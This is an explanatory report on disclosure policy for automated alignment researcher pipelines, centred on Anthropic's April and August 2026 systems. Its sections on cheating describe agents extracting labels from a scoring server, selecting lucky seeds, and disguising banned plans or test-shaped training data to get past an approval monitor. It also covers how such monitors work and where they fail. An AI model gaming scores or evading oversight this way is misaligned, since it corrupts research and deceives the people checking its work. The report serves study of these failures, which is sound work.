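# Disclosure policy for AI systems that automate alignment research

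## What an automated alignment pipeline contains and what can be disclosed

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, and how to tell whether they do. Much of it consists of experiments on existing models. A researcher picks a fault, such as a chatbot's habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes, trains a model with a change meant to reduce it, and measures whether the fault has shrunk. An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses such experiments in a loop, without step-by-step human direction. The pipeline consists of the agent and the surrounding software, tests, monitors and computing power it needs. Disclosure policy determines who outside the developer can see, run or copy each part.

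The idea became a company plan in July 2023. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" using 20% of the compute the company had secured so far, spread over four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), that the automated researcher would then work out how to align AI far more capable than people. OpenAI also promised to share the results broadly. Its definition of success, given in a footnote, included convincing the machine learning and safety community that the problem was solved, which would be hard to do without showing them the evidence.

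Working systems followed in 2026. In March, Zhang, Sleight and Benton released an agent that repairs safety failures by further training (*A3*). In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). Both systems, and the August system used as the example below, came from Anthropic and its fellows programme.

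### One experiment, from literature search to next proposal

For *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built a harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory, instructions and a way to submit experiments. In one run, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel to reduce sycophancy in the target model, Qwen3.5-2B, which is small and open. The paper defines sycophancy as caving to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth.

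Before the researcher agents start, four "librarian" agents search the web and write a shared survey of earlier methods. Each short entry gives the idea, the training objective and the settings needed to repeat the method. Every researcher agent also gets a briefing that describes the fault, names the public tests, gives the target model's current score on each and lists the rules. The briefing contains no test questions.

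An agent then ranks a few candidate methods and writes up the top one as a "mini-paper". Chen and colleagues publish an example that targets sycophancy. In it, the target model answers a question and receives a scripted objection ("Are you sure?"). The same model then writes two continuations, one that keeps its answer and one that gives in. Training raises the probability of the first relative to the second, using a frozen copy of the original model as the reference. The harness locks the mini-paper before any results exist, so the agent cannot change its rationale afterwards.

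The method then needs approval. One monitor, a Claude model, reads the code and rejects any method that uses test data or takes training data from a stronger model. A second check compares the code with the mini-paper and rejects the method if the two differ in substance. If the agent edits the code, the new version also needs approval. Training takes about 30 minutes on one data-centre chip.

A separate program does the scoring. For each test it computes how much of the distance to a perfect score the method has closed:

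closed fraction = (new score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

For example, a model that starts at a hypothetical 0.6 and reaches 0.7 has closed a quarter of the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean across the tests (the nth root of the product of the n fractions). A method that closes half the gap on two of three tests and none of it on the third therefore scores zero, where an ordinary average would give it one-third. The program also disqualifies a method if the trained model gets clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

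The score and the code go onto a shared leaderboard and forum. The agent records what it tried in a memory file, starts a fresh session, reads what the other four agents have found, and proposes something else. The agents hill-climb, meaning they repeatedly change a method and keep whatever raises the score, for up to 48 hours. In the sycophancy run, they tried 221 methods, and the best closed 26% of the gap. A held-out test, which the agents never see, then shows whether the gain is general. For sycophancy, the test was a different dataset in which a user pushes back over several turns. The harness stored it under a user account whose files the agents' processes had no permission to read.

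An automated alignment pipeline does not require a large laboratory. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) gave an OpenAI model one server and twelve hours to make another model safer. The OpenAI model could check its work on 338 questions an unlimited number of times. Skye and Eam withheld another 337 questions until it had committed to a final candidate.

### Work that comes with a score

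The loop can run only if something returns a numerical score, which restricts the kinds of alignment research it can do. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides this research into three useful categories. Empirical research involves designing and running experiments with a given aim. Conceptual research involves using theory and judgement to decide what to aim for and how to measure it. Direct work makes a particular AI system more aligned, for instance by auditing its training data or supervising it during training. Cotton-Barratt likens the difference between empirical and direct work to that between science and engineering.

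Designing tests counts as conceptual work under this scheme, even though experimenters usually do it themselves. So the sycophancy run was empirical research that relied on earlier conceptual work, in which people chose three tests to represent sycophancy. Chen and colleagues also did some direct work when they had agents repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and those agents were also trying to raise a score.

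Wen and colleagues call such problems "outcome-gradable" and think the bottleneck will move to designing evaluations. Automating that step looks harder. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that create benchmarks and found that humans still play a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. Publishing a harness therefore gives outsiders the system that runs the search, but the judgement about whether the search was worth doing is mostly contained in the tests.

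### The parts, and what each is good for

A developer can release or withhold ten parts more or less independently.

| Part | What an outsider can check with it | What an outsider can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's model | Whether the same agent succeeds again | A research worker for other tasks; paid access is enough |
| Harness code | Whether the software enforces the stated rules | The whole loop, with another agent or another goal |
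| Prompts | What the agents knew, and whether hints gave answers away | Instructions for a new task |
| Public tests | Whether the score measures the fault it is named after | A yardstick for other models |
| Held-out tests | Whether the gain reaches beyond the tests used in the search | A second yardstick, until agents start training on it |
| Monitor | Which kinds of cheating it catches and misses | Oversight for other pipelines, or practice in evading it |
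| Transcripts | What the agents tried, dropped or concealed | A record of dead ends; training data for research agents |
| Discovered methods | Whether the gain appears again, on this model or others | A training recipe |
| Trained weights | Whether the reported scores are right, with no retraining | The repaired model itself |
| Written report | Whether the reasoning holds together | Ideas, and often enough detail to rebuild other parts |

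The table omits computing power because nobody can publish it. Even so, only people who can afford enough of it can use the items listed. The April search, for example, cost Wen and colleagues roughly $18,000.

Held-out tests are unusual because disclosing them can spoil them. The August harness hid its held-out data from the agents, but the report names the datasets, and the agents in such a harness search the web. An agent in a later run could find a dataset's name and build training data to match. The monitor's ban on test data would then have to prevent the contamination that secrecy prevented before.

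Reproduction and replication need different parts of the pipeline. Reproduction means rerunning the original code and data to check the reported result. Replication means testing the same claim with new code, data or models. Reproducing a single discovered method takes only the code and half an hour on the right chip. Reproducing the search that found it is less exact, because the agents may take a different path each time. Anthropic's summary of the August work reports that one run on deception closed 82% of the gap and that the average over several runs was 85%. Rerunning the search can confirm a success rate like that without finding the same method.

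Replication can fail where reproduction would succeed. Wen and colleagues took one of their agents' best ideas, which had worked on small open models, and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, within the noise. They suspect that the signal they got from the larger model was too weak, and they may be right. An outsider rerunning a perfect copy of the original code and data would not have discovered the problem. Full release helps reproduction more than replication, for which a careful description may be enough. Writing new code also avoids inheriting the old bugs.

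### The options

Five arrangements recur, running from most to least open:

- Open release: anyone can download the part, run it and change it.
- Staged release: the developer publishes in steps, say the report first and the code some months later, and can stop between steps if something goes wrong.
- Gated access: approved users can run or inspect something that is not public.
- Private use with outside review: the developer keeps the pipeline but shows outsiders enough of it for them to reach a judgement of their own.
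- Private use without outside review: only the developer sees the pipeline, and everyone else has the developer's word, or hears nothing.

Parts of a single project can be disclosed to different degrees, so calling a project "open" or "closed" is not very informative without specifying which part. In the August project, Chen and colleagues published the harness code and benchmarks online. The agent's model is a commercial service that anyone can pay to use, but outsiders cannot inspect it. The early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that the agents repaired was an internal checkpoint, so outsiders can read about that experiment but cannot rerun it.

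### Four considerations

Capability spillover is the help that a safety publication gives to people making AI more capable. Repurposing a harness takes little work, since the same loop can improve coding scores if someone replaces the sycophancy tests with coding tests. Cotton-Barratt says that the abilities needed to automate empirical alignment research overlap very heavily with those needed to automate capabilities research. How much this matters in practice is disputed. *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* urges researchers to keep private any insights that could push the capabilities frontier. It acknowledges that this slows research and suggests sharing freely within a network of people committed to not using the insights that way. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes that states open-source their alignment code, training procedures and evaluations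 while keeping capabilities private. That proposal depends on separating alignment work from capabilities work, which is probably feasible for a recipe against sycophancy but much less so for the loop that found it.

Work is reproducible if outsiders can rerun it and get the reported result. Releasing code, tests and exact settings makes this easier, but it becomes harder whenever the agent's model changes or is no longer sold.

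An AI-generated finding can reproduce every time and still be wrong, so reproducibility alone does not make it trustworthy. If an agent raised its score without achieving what the score was meant to measure (reward hacking), rerunning the code reproduces the hack. Reading the work carefully may not be enough either. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that training AI on human approval concentrates its mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. *Aligning Autoresearch* includes a benchmark on locating reward hacks, and current research agents do not do well enough on it to take over the checking.

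Misuse, unlike spillover, requires harmful intent. A loop that searches for training methods to make a model refuse dangerous requests could search for methods to make it comply if someone reversed the score. There is some demand for compliant models. Skye and Eam set out to repair a publicly available version of Google's Gemma whose refusals someone had already removed.

These considerations conflict because the same part often serves several purposes. Transcripts are the clearest case. A sceptical reader wants them more than almost anything else because they show the failed attempts and any cheating. But Wen and colleagues point out that such logs are also directly useful for training future research agents, which need not work on safety. Similarly, outsiders cannot judge what the monitor misses without seeing how it works, but an agent that has read the monitor's instructions is better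 placed to evade it. Withholding the held-out test keeps it useful for the next run but means readers cannot check the most important score. Gated access eases some of this by letting a few people check the withheld material, though everyone else must then trust those people, whom the developer usually chooses.

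## Anthropic's weak-to-strong researcher, April 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic published an automated alignment pipeline and reported that its agents scored more than four times as high as two of the researchers who built them. How much weight outsiders should give this result depends on what the score measures and how much of the work other people can repeat.

### Weak-to-strong supervision

The agents worked on a problem from an OpenAI paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones, but it may stop working once a model writes a million lines of intricate code. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proposed a version of the problem that researchers can study now, in which a small model takes the place of the human supervisor and a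 larger, more capable model takes the place of the future AI. Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who co-wrote the paper, later co-wrote the April study at Anthropic.

The experiment has three steps:

1. Train the small model on correct labels and measure its accuracy. This is the weak score. The small model then labels new examples and gets some of them wrong.
2. Train the large model on those flawed labels and measure its accuracy. This is the result.
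3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between the weak score and the ceiling that the large model covers without seeing any correct labels:

PGR = (result − weak score) / (ceiling − weak score)

Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A large model that reaches 75% after learning from the small one has a PGR of (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. The PGR is 0 if the large model only matches the small one, and negative if it does worse. In this example, a PGR of 0.97 would mean an accuracy of 79.4%, not 97%.

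A student can beat its teacher because a large model often knows how to do the task already, and the labels only have to bring that knowledge out. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. Adding a training term that rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own predictions raised this to nearly 80%. The methods did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is close to the task Anthropic's agents later worked on.

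Burns and colleagues also give two reasons why the stand-in may be too easy. Future models will probably be good at imitating human mistakes, whereas today's large models may not be especially good at imitating a small model's mistakes. Today's models were also trained on plenty of human-level work on these tasks, but no training data contains examples of superhuman work. A higher PGR does not remove either difference.

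### How the agents searched

Wen and colleagues used two small open-weight Qwen models. The teacher has 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, so each training run takes less than two hours. They built three datasets of two-way choices, covering which of two chat answers people prefer, whether a solution to a maths problem is correct, and whether a piece of code is correct. The agents searched for methods on the chat data. Agents had found too many ways to cheat on the maths and code data, so Wen and colleagues kept those two sets for checking whether the methods carried over.

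Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents ran in parallel, each in its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment). The researchers removed the correct labels from the sandboxes. To test an idea, an agent sent its student model's predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR score. Agents could do this without limit. They posted findings to a shared forum and exchanged code through shared storage. The researchers did not prescribe a workflow. In development runs, a fixed sequence of steps had led agents to start full training runs before checking whether an idea's premise held.

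The researchers gave each agent a starting direction. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the announcement of the study, one agent's prompt recommended interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another's suggested reweighting the training data. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, quotes the researchers' description of the directions as "very ambiguous and short". But nine agents without directions soon settled on a few approaches, such as training the student on its own predictions, and finished at almost three times the human score, compared with more than four times for the agents that had directions. Anyone who wants to rerun the search therefore needs the directions as well as the code.

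### What the scores show

For the human baseline, two of the authors spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days. This took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the two people were adjusting existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more working hours. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) call it a "bounded human comparison" in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The 0.97 is also the best of many attempts, all scored on the same test data. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions effectively made this a validation set, meaning data used to choose between methods. Some of the score may therefore come from selecting a lucky attempt.

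The maths and coding checks are better evidence. Wen and colleagues took two methods that agents had found on the chat data and applied them to the other tasks. They could retune the settings but not add or remove components. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, and even the lower score was double the human baseline. The second method scored 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on coding. It relied heavily on the student model's predictions before any training, which were much poorer for code. So at least one method relied on something more general than a quirk of the chat data.

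The two published accounts of the failed production test on Claude Sonnet 4 differ on which method Anthropic tried. Anthropic says it was the agents' "most effective method", and Clark repeats this. The paper says it was EM Posterior, which had scored 0.78 on the small models. The paper seems likely to be right, given how much detail it provides, and if so, no production test of the method that scored 0.97 has been reported.

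EM Posterior tries to correct the teacher's labels before the student learns from them. For each example it combines two estimates: which answer the untrained student leans towards, and how often the teacher is right on examples of that kind. The combination follows Bayes' rule:

P(A is correct | teacher's label) ∝ P(teacher's label | A is correct) × P(A is correct, from the student's leaning)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time on a certain kind of example, whichever answer is correct. If the student gives answer A a 70% chance and the teacher picks B, the weight for A is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 and the weight for B is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The probability of A is then 0.28 / 0.46, or about 61%, so the method replaces the teacher's label with A. If the student instead gives each answer a 50% chance, the probability of A falls to 40% and the method keeps the teacher's label.

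Something like the second case happened with Sonnet 4, whose preferences between pairs of answers were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues had only asked it to choose A or B in a single token. They think letting it reason first might have drawn out a stronger signal, but they have not reported trying this.

The April result is also limited because most research questions have no score like PGR. Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 in model credits for each. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors firmly rejected both write-ups. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and they answered criticism by adding caveats. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had done the work. Still, the agents failed mainly at judgement,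 which people had largely supplied in the April study. People also chose the problem, built the tests and threw out the entries that cheated, which Clark overlooks in describing setting research directions as "the only meaningful role a human played in this research".

### How the agents cheated

The agents found several ways to raise PGR without learning anything useful from the weak teacher:

- On maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. It ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer.
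- On coding, agents grouped the solutions by which AI model had apparently written them and worked out which groups were more often right. Wen and colleagues had drawn solutions from many models precisely to avoid this kind of giveaway.
- Also on coding, agents wrote tests, ran the programs and read off which ones worked. A programmer might do exactly that, but it bypasses both the teacher and the student, so it says nothing about weak supervision.
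- Agents trained the same method with many random seeds (the arbitrary numbers that fix a run's chance elements), kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one.
- Agents extracted correct labels from the scoring server. An agent would flip its prediction on one example, resubmit and see whether the PGR went up or down. It did this for the five examples it was least sure of.

The last two hacks exploit the scoring server, so choosing a cleaner dataset would not prevent them. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, around ten over hundreds of hours. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and cheated in the same ways. None of the authors had predicted these hacks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

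Anthropic says it detected the hacks and disqualified the entries, but neither the announcement nor the paper explains how it detected them or gives the number of entries removed. This gap matters because readers who trust the 0.97 must also trust that the researchers caught every hack that mattered. For the August 2026 system, by contrast, Chen and colleagues describe their cheating monitor and count what it caught.

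Runs by the AI safety organisation Arcadia Impact suggest that such cheating is easy to miss. In *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, it describes having four to six Claude agents compete on a leaderboard for about 16 hours. In one run, the researcher in charge thought all the agents had done valuable work. The team then copied the agents' conversations partway through and asked the copies what they were doing. One agent had decided that the hidden score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical entries in a row, hoping one would score well by chance. Another had stopped using the public test and was optimising directly against the hidden one. The team could discover this only because it had the conversations.

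### What Anthropic released

Wen and colleagues say they released the sandbox environment, datasets and baseline methods. Anthropic adds that the agents' starting directions are public too. SourcePulse's software catalogue entry for the code repository, *automated-w2s-research*, lists the Claude-powered research agent, a dashboard for managing experiments and the scoring server, and gives the licence as MIT. That licence lets anyone use, change and sell the software, including for capabilities work and inside closed commercial products, as long as the copyright notice stays with it.

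None of these descriptions mentions the agents' transcripts, the trained weights or the code of the winning methods. The paper does include pseudocode (an outline of a program's steps) for five of the agents' methods. These five scored between 0.62 and 0.93, so the paper has no pseudocode for a method that scored 0.97.

| Claim | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|
| Tuned earlier methods reach 0.23 | Rerun the baselines on the same data and the same open models |
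| Agents can reach about 0.97 | Repeat the search with paid access to Claude and rented chips, at a similar cost, and perhaps find different methods |
| The best method scores 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding | Test it on the public data, given the method's code or a full description |
| Agents cheat in the ways described | Watch for the same hacks in a new run; checking the original entries would take the transcripts |
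| One method gave no significant gain on Sonnet 4 | Nothing directly: the weights, the training system and the production data are private |

The nearest available substitute for the Sonnet 4 test is to try the methods on a larger open model. That would test the broader claim that the methods may not scale, but it could not show what happened at Anthropic, or even which method Anthropic tried.

The quickest way to rerun the search is to run the agent as an ordinary process on the user's own machine, but SourcePulse warns that this may let the agent reach the correct labels. *Sandbox for Automated Weak-to-Strong AI Alignment Research* (2026), a machine-written summary of the repository's instructions, describes this mode as suitable only for debugging and recommends an isolated container for real runs. Someone who missed the warning could get a very high PGR and believe they had confirmed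 the result. The download also includes the labels, since users need them to run their own scoring server, and a future agent with web access might be able to fetch them.

No one outside Anthropic appears to have published a reproduction or replication of the April result. The repository had 279 bookmarks about three months after its creation, but SourcePulse counted no new problem reports or proposed changes in the month before its listing. People may have used the code without saying so. Arcadia Impact's runs are the closest to an independent check, but they used different tasks and software. They support the claim that competing agents chase noise in a score, but they don't show whether 0.97 is right.

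PGR at least makes checking fairly simple. Other papers, including *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), already use the measure, and the models are small enough to train on modest hardware. The main obstacle to verifying the best method, rather than the search that found it, is obtaining the method.

### "Alien science"

Wen and colleagues use the phrase "alien science" for discoveries that people would not have thought of and may not be able to verify. They regard one of the agents' methods, Overlap Density, as already somewhat alien. It chooses which of the teacher's labels to trust based on the student's internal representation of each example. A label gets a higher rating if it is predictable from that representation, similar examples carry the same label, there are many similar examples, and the teacher was moderately confident. The student then trains on the top-rated half.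 The method scored 0.75.

The combination is unusual, but a person can follow it. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and checking the agents' ideas still takes them far less time than coming up with the ideas would have. They expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results. Research would then amount to raising a score without understanding why it rises. Anthropic adds that ideas might become corrupted in ways that people struggle to catch.

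Publishing the code would not solve this, because rerunning an unintelligible method cannot show whether it relies on a general principle or on a quirk of the dataset. The usual safeguard, a test on data from a different source, can also fail, because both datasets may contain the pattern that the method exploits. On maths and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on test sets that Wen and colleagues had drawn from different or harder problems.

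Wen and colleagues knew what each method in the April study relied on, so they could explain why one method broke down on code and why EM Posterior did little for Sonnet 4. With only a working program, they would have seen two bad scores and had little idea what to fix. A useful release would therefore explain how the method works, give evidence that each component contributes, and state the conditions under which the method is expected to fail. The agents usually produced some of this information by running extensive ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time to see whether it matters.

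It is less clear who should write the account. Wen and colleagues suggest training agents to make their work legible, and the August system requires a readable description of each method before the method runs. But Arcadia Impact found that its agents' language always became harder to understand over a run, even when the underlying work seemed reasonable. A fluent account can also be wrong in ways that reviewers miss, which Bowkis and colleagues treat as a general danger in automated alignment research.

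A commenter on *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* suggested a test in which the research agent would submit written instructions instead of a finished program. A second agent would build the method from those instructions alone, and only its version would be scored. The first agent would then lose points if it left out something essential. The two agents might still communicate in terms that no person could follow, so a person would also have to read the instructions.

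## Anthropic's safety-training harness, August 2026

Four months after the weak-to-strong study, Anthropic published a second pipeline. Its agents use further training to try to remove faults that public tests already measure, such as sycophancy and deception. Chen and colleagues claimed that the agents could do this for ten faults while preserving the model's general capability. The evidence for the repairs is fairly strong, but the evidence on capability is weaker, and outsiders cannot check the experiment on Anthropic's own model.

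### A3, the March system

A3, which Zhang and colleagues had open-sourced in March, was a simpler attempt at the same job. A user gives A3 one example of unsafe behaviour, and A3 hypothesises why the request worked and writes more requests that might work for similar reasons. It pairs each with a harmless counterpart so that the repaired model does not just learn to refuse everything. It sets aside some of the most unusual hypotheses as a final test. A second agent then fine-tunes the target model repeatedly, changing the data mix and training settings after each attempt.

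On the open model Qwen-2.5-7B, A3 cut the failure rate on an outside sycophancy benchmark from 68% to 42%, with little change on two capability tests. It also made the model more even-handed on politics and harder to jailbreak (to trick into helping with harmful requests). A3 helped Llama 3.1 8B much less, lowering its sycophancy failure rate by only a little over two points. Training easily eroded Llama's general abilities, so the agent used 85% of the training budget on ordinary material to protect them. When Zhang and colleagues instead trained Llama on a fixed data mix with the settings that had suited Qwen, its score on a hard knowledge test fell from 46% to 12%. The data mix and settings that are safe for one model can badly damage another, which is a reason to publish the system that finds them as well as the data mixes and settings themselves.

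A3 chooses data and settings, but people chose the training procedure. The August agents write their own.

### What the harness stops an agent from doing

The August harness runs the loop already described for sycophancy. Its four literature agents divide the survey into general safety training, methods for the particular fault, the fault's causes and measurement, and recent research in related areas. Each mini-paper must cite at least five works. The monitor that compares the mini-paper with the code also rejects a method if the mini-paper omits a detail needed to reproduce it. For scoring, the agent submits a trained model, not a list of answers, and receives only summary scores, so it cannot work out the correct labels by flipping one answer at a time, as agents did in April.

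Chen and colleagues tried to find out which parts of the harness matter by removing them one at a time in the sycophancy task. Without the shared forum and leaderboard, the best score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. With web access switched off, a ready-made literature survey raised the score from 20.7% to 29.4%. But they ran each version only once, and scores from repeat runs of the same version differ by more than these gaps.

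If the survey matters, exact reproduction becomes harder because the literature agents search the live web, so a run today would start from a different survey. The agents could also find the August paper, which includes a winning recipe.

### Why one neglected test is costly

Each fault has three to five scored tests, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each. A method that closes 0.8 of the gap on two tests and 0.1 on a third scores 0.4, the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1. The ordinary average, about 0.57, would make the method look better than it is.

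The geometric mean also gives the agent more reason to improve the weak test next. Raising that test's score from 0.1 to 0.2 lifts the overall score from 0.40 to 0.50, while raising one of the strong tests from 0.8 to 0.9 lifts it only to 0.42. With an ordinary average, both improvements would raise the overall score by the same amount.

Chen and colleagues also tried the search with a single test. Agents working on prompt injection closed 71% of the gap on the one test they could see. The winning method closed 2% of the gap on a second test of the same fault and made the model worse on a third (−12%). Someone who downloads the harness and adds a single benchmark should expect something similar. The results depend heavily on the choice of tests, and people chose the tests by inspecting about 25 questions and 25 model answers by hand for each candidate benchmark.

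### Results on ten faults

The table gives the main results from Chen and colleagues. They reran the chosen training method on a second, larger model, and the last column shows how much larger it was.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Methods tried | Gap closed | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 44 | 96% | 2× |
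| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | 163 | 82% | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 151 | 79% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 152 | 67% | 1.8× |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 170 | 60% | 2× |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 209 | 57% | 3.7× |
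| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | 162 | 41% | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 200 | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 188 | 39% | 2× |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 221 | 26% | 2× |

The tests and the target models differ from row to row, so the percentages don't show which faults are easiest to fix. For each fault, Chen and colleagues also picked the small open model with the most room to improve.

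On all ten faults, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out test. Chen and colleagues then used that test to choose among the leading methods, so it was no longer an independent check on the method they chose. For that check they used Petri, an open-source tool in which one model tries to draw out bad behaviour in conversation and another scores the result. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every fault and conversation length. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both roles in Petri. Claude models had also proposed and approved the methods, so a blind spot they share could go undetected at all three stages.

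The gains also held on the larger models. Replicating a result on new models is more informative than rerunning the original code, but the largest model here had only 14 billion parameters. In April, a method that worked on small models did almost nothing for Claude Sonnet 4.

### The best of about 150

Each figure in the "gap closed" column comes from the best of many attempts, about 150 in a typical run. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this selection biases the figure upwards, because the best attempt, like the 0.97 method in April, probably did well partly by luck.

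If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of three points, the best score would be about eight points above that method's true value, on average. Real methods differ in quality, so the actual bias is probably smaller. Repeating the whole search doesn't remove the bias, because each run would again select the highest score. To remove it, someone would have to retrain the winning method and score it on questions that weren't used to choose it.

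Chen and colleagues tested four methods from different places on the leaderboard for deception, running 100 Petri audits on each. The worst possible score was 10. The untrained model scored 7.5. A method near the bottom of the leaderboard scored 8.1, so training had made the model more deceptive even though the method had a positive leaderboard score. A method near the middle scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7, a difference well within the noise. In a similar check on prompt injection, the winner was only slightly better than the middle method (2.1 against 2.5).

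Four methods on each of two faults are too few to show where the benefit levels off, but the results suggest that the second half of the increase in score did little for the model's behaviour in open conversation. The 82% for deception is therefore better evidence that the agents found a useful kind of training than that the top-ranked method is better than those ranked just below it.

### The human baseline

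Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety (2.5 years on average). They had up to eight hours to write down a training method, and they proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults. The team then implemented each idea and trained the target model with it three times. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

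The people who proposed ideas never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. This matters because the overall score is a geometric mean, so an idea that fixes three tests but leaves a fourth unchanged scores zero. An agent that gets a zero can look at the score for each test and try again. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. The number of attempts also differed greatly, as the best human idea was the best of between one and seven. Chen and colleagues say they do not treat this as a direct comparison.

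Anthropic repeats that caveat in its summary, but its chart on deception compares 85% for the agents with 20% for the humans. The 85% averages the best method from each run, but the 20% averages all six human ideas, the best of which closed about 68%. In the text, Anthropic says Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which is a much fairer comparison.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether human ideas help as a starting point. They launched 30 runs that each began from one person's idea and 30 that did not, and the two groups performed about equally well. In April, by contrast, vague starting directions improved the results considerably. One possible reason for the difference is that the August agents begin with a literature survey. Another is that the effect of a starting point fades. In runs on jailbreaks, five agents with five different human ideas explored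 more widely at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods.

### Capability losses that pass the check

The harness tests the trained model on general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, but it rejects a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lies entirely below the original model's.

The instruction-following test has only 200 prompts, so both scores have wide margins of error. Chen and colleagues estimate that a method can lose roughly 11 to 13 points and still pass. Instruction-following fell with all ten winning methods. It fell by 9.5 to 12 points with the methods for five faults (prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy violation and hallucination). The reward hacking method, which had the highest safety score, also lost 10 points in mathematics. General knowledge scores were flat or higher with eight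 of the ten methods.

Any one of these drops could be chance, but ten out of ten is hard to explain that way. If training had no effect on instruction-following, ten drops in ten runs would be as likely as ten tails in ten coin flips, about 1 in 1,000. The runs share prompts and some share a target model, so the real odds are less extreme, but by far the most likely explanation is that training reduced instruction-following. Chen and colleagues accurately say in their appendix that the check rules out a collapse but does not establish that capability is unchanged. Anthropic says in its summary that Claude found fixes "without degrading capabilities", which the results do not support.

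Anyone who uses the harness to repair their own model inherits this tolerance unless they change it. A stricter check would need little extra computing. Both models answer the same 200 prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt would reveal smaller losses than comparing their averages.

### Thirty-nine flagged methods

The April paper described its agents' cheating but did not count it. In August, Chen and colleagues had a Claude model read the full record of every attempt, including the agent's reasoning. The records were too long to read at once, so the model read them in pieces and gave each piece a suspicion score from 1 to 5. If any piece scored 4 or more, the whole attempt was flagged, and Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the full record.

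This process confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. Some attempts fall into more than one category:

- In 26, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".
- In 10, the agent built training data that copied the format of a test and tried to keep the approval monitor from noticing.
- In 8, the agent disguised a banned plan to get it past the reviewer.

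Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. Chen and colleagues report none of the flagged methods as winners.

The 2.4% figure counts only the cheating that the monitor caught. Chen and colleagues do not report planting known cheats to measure how many the monitor misses, so the true rate is unknown. The monitor also depends on agents being open about what they are doing. Anthropic says it is "cautiously optimistic" because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning, but warns that future models might not. Chen and colleagues also say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

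The method counts in the results table also add up to 1,660, which is 59 more than the monitor covered. There may be a mundane explanation, such as different rules for counting failed submissions. Public transcripts would resolve the discrepancy and let outsiders run a different monitor over the same records. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports that such logs were hard to interpret even with full access, which is some reason to want a second monitor.

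### The test on Claude Opus 4.8

In the main experiments, a strong model aligns much weaker ones. A developer would eventually want today's model to help align a stronger successor. Chen and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 5 align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual process. The gap in ability was small. Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158 on an index of general capability by the research group Epoch AI.

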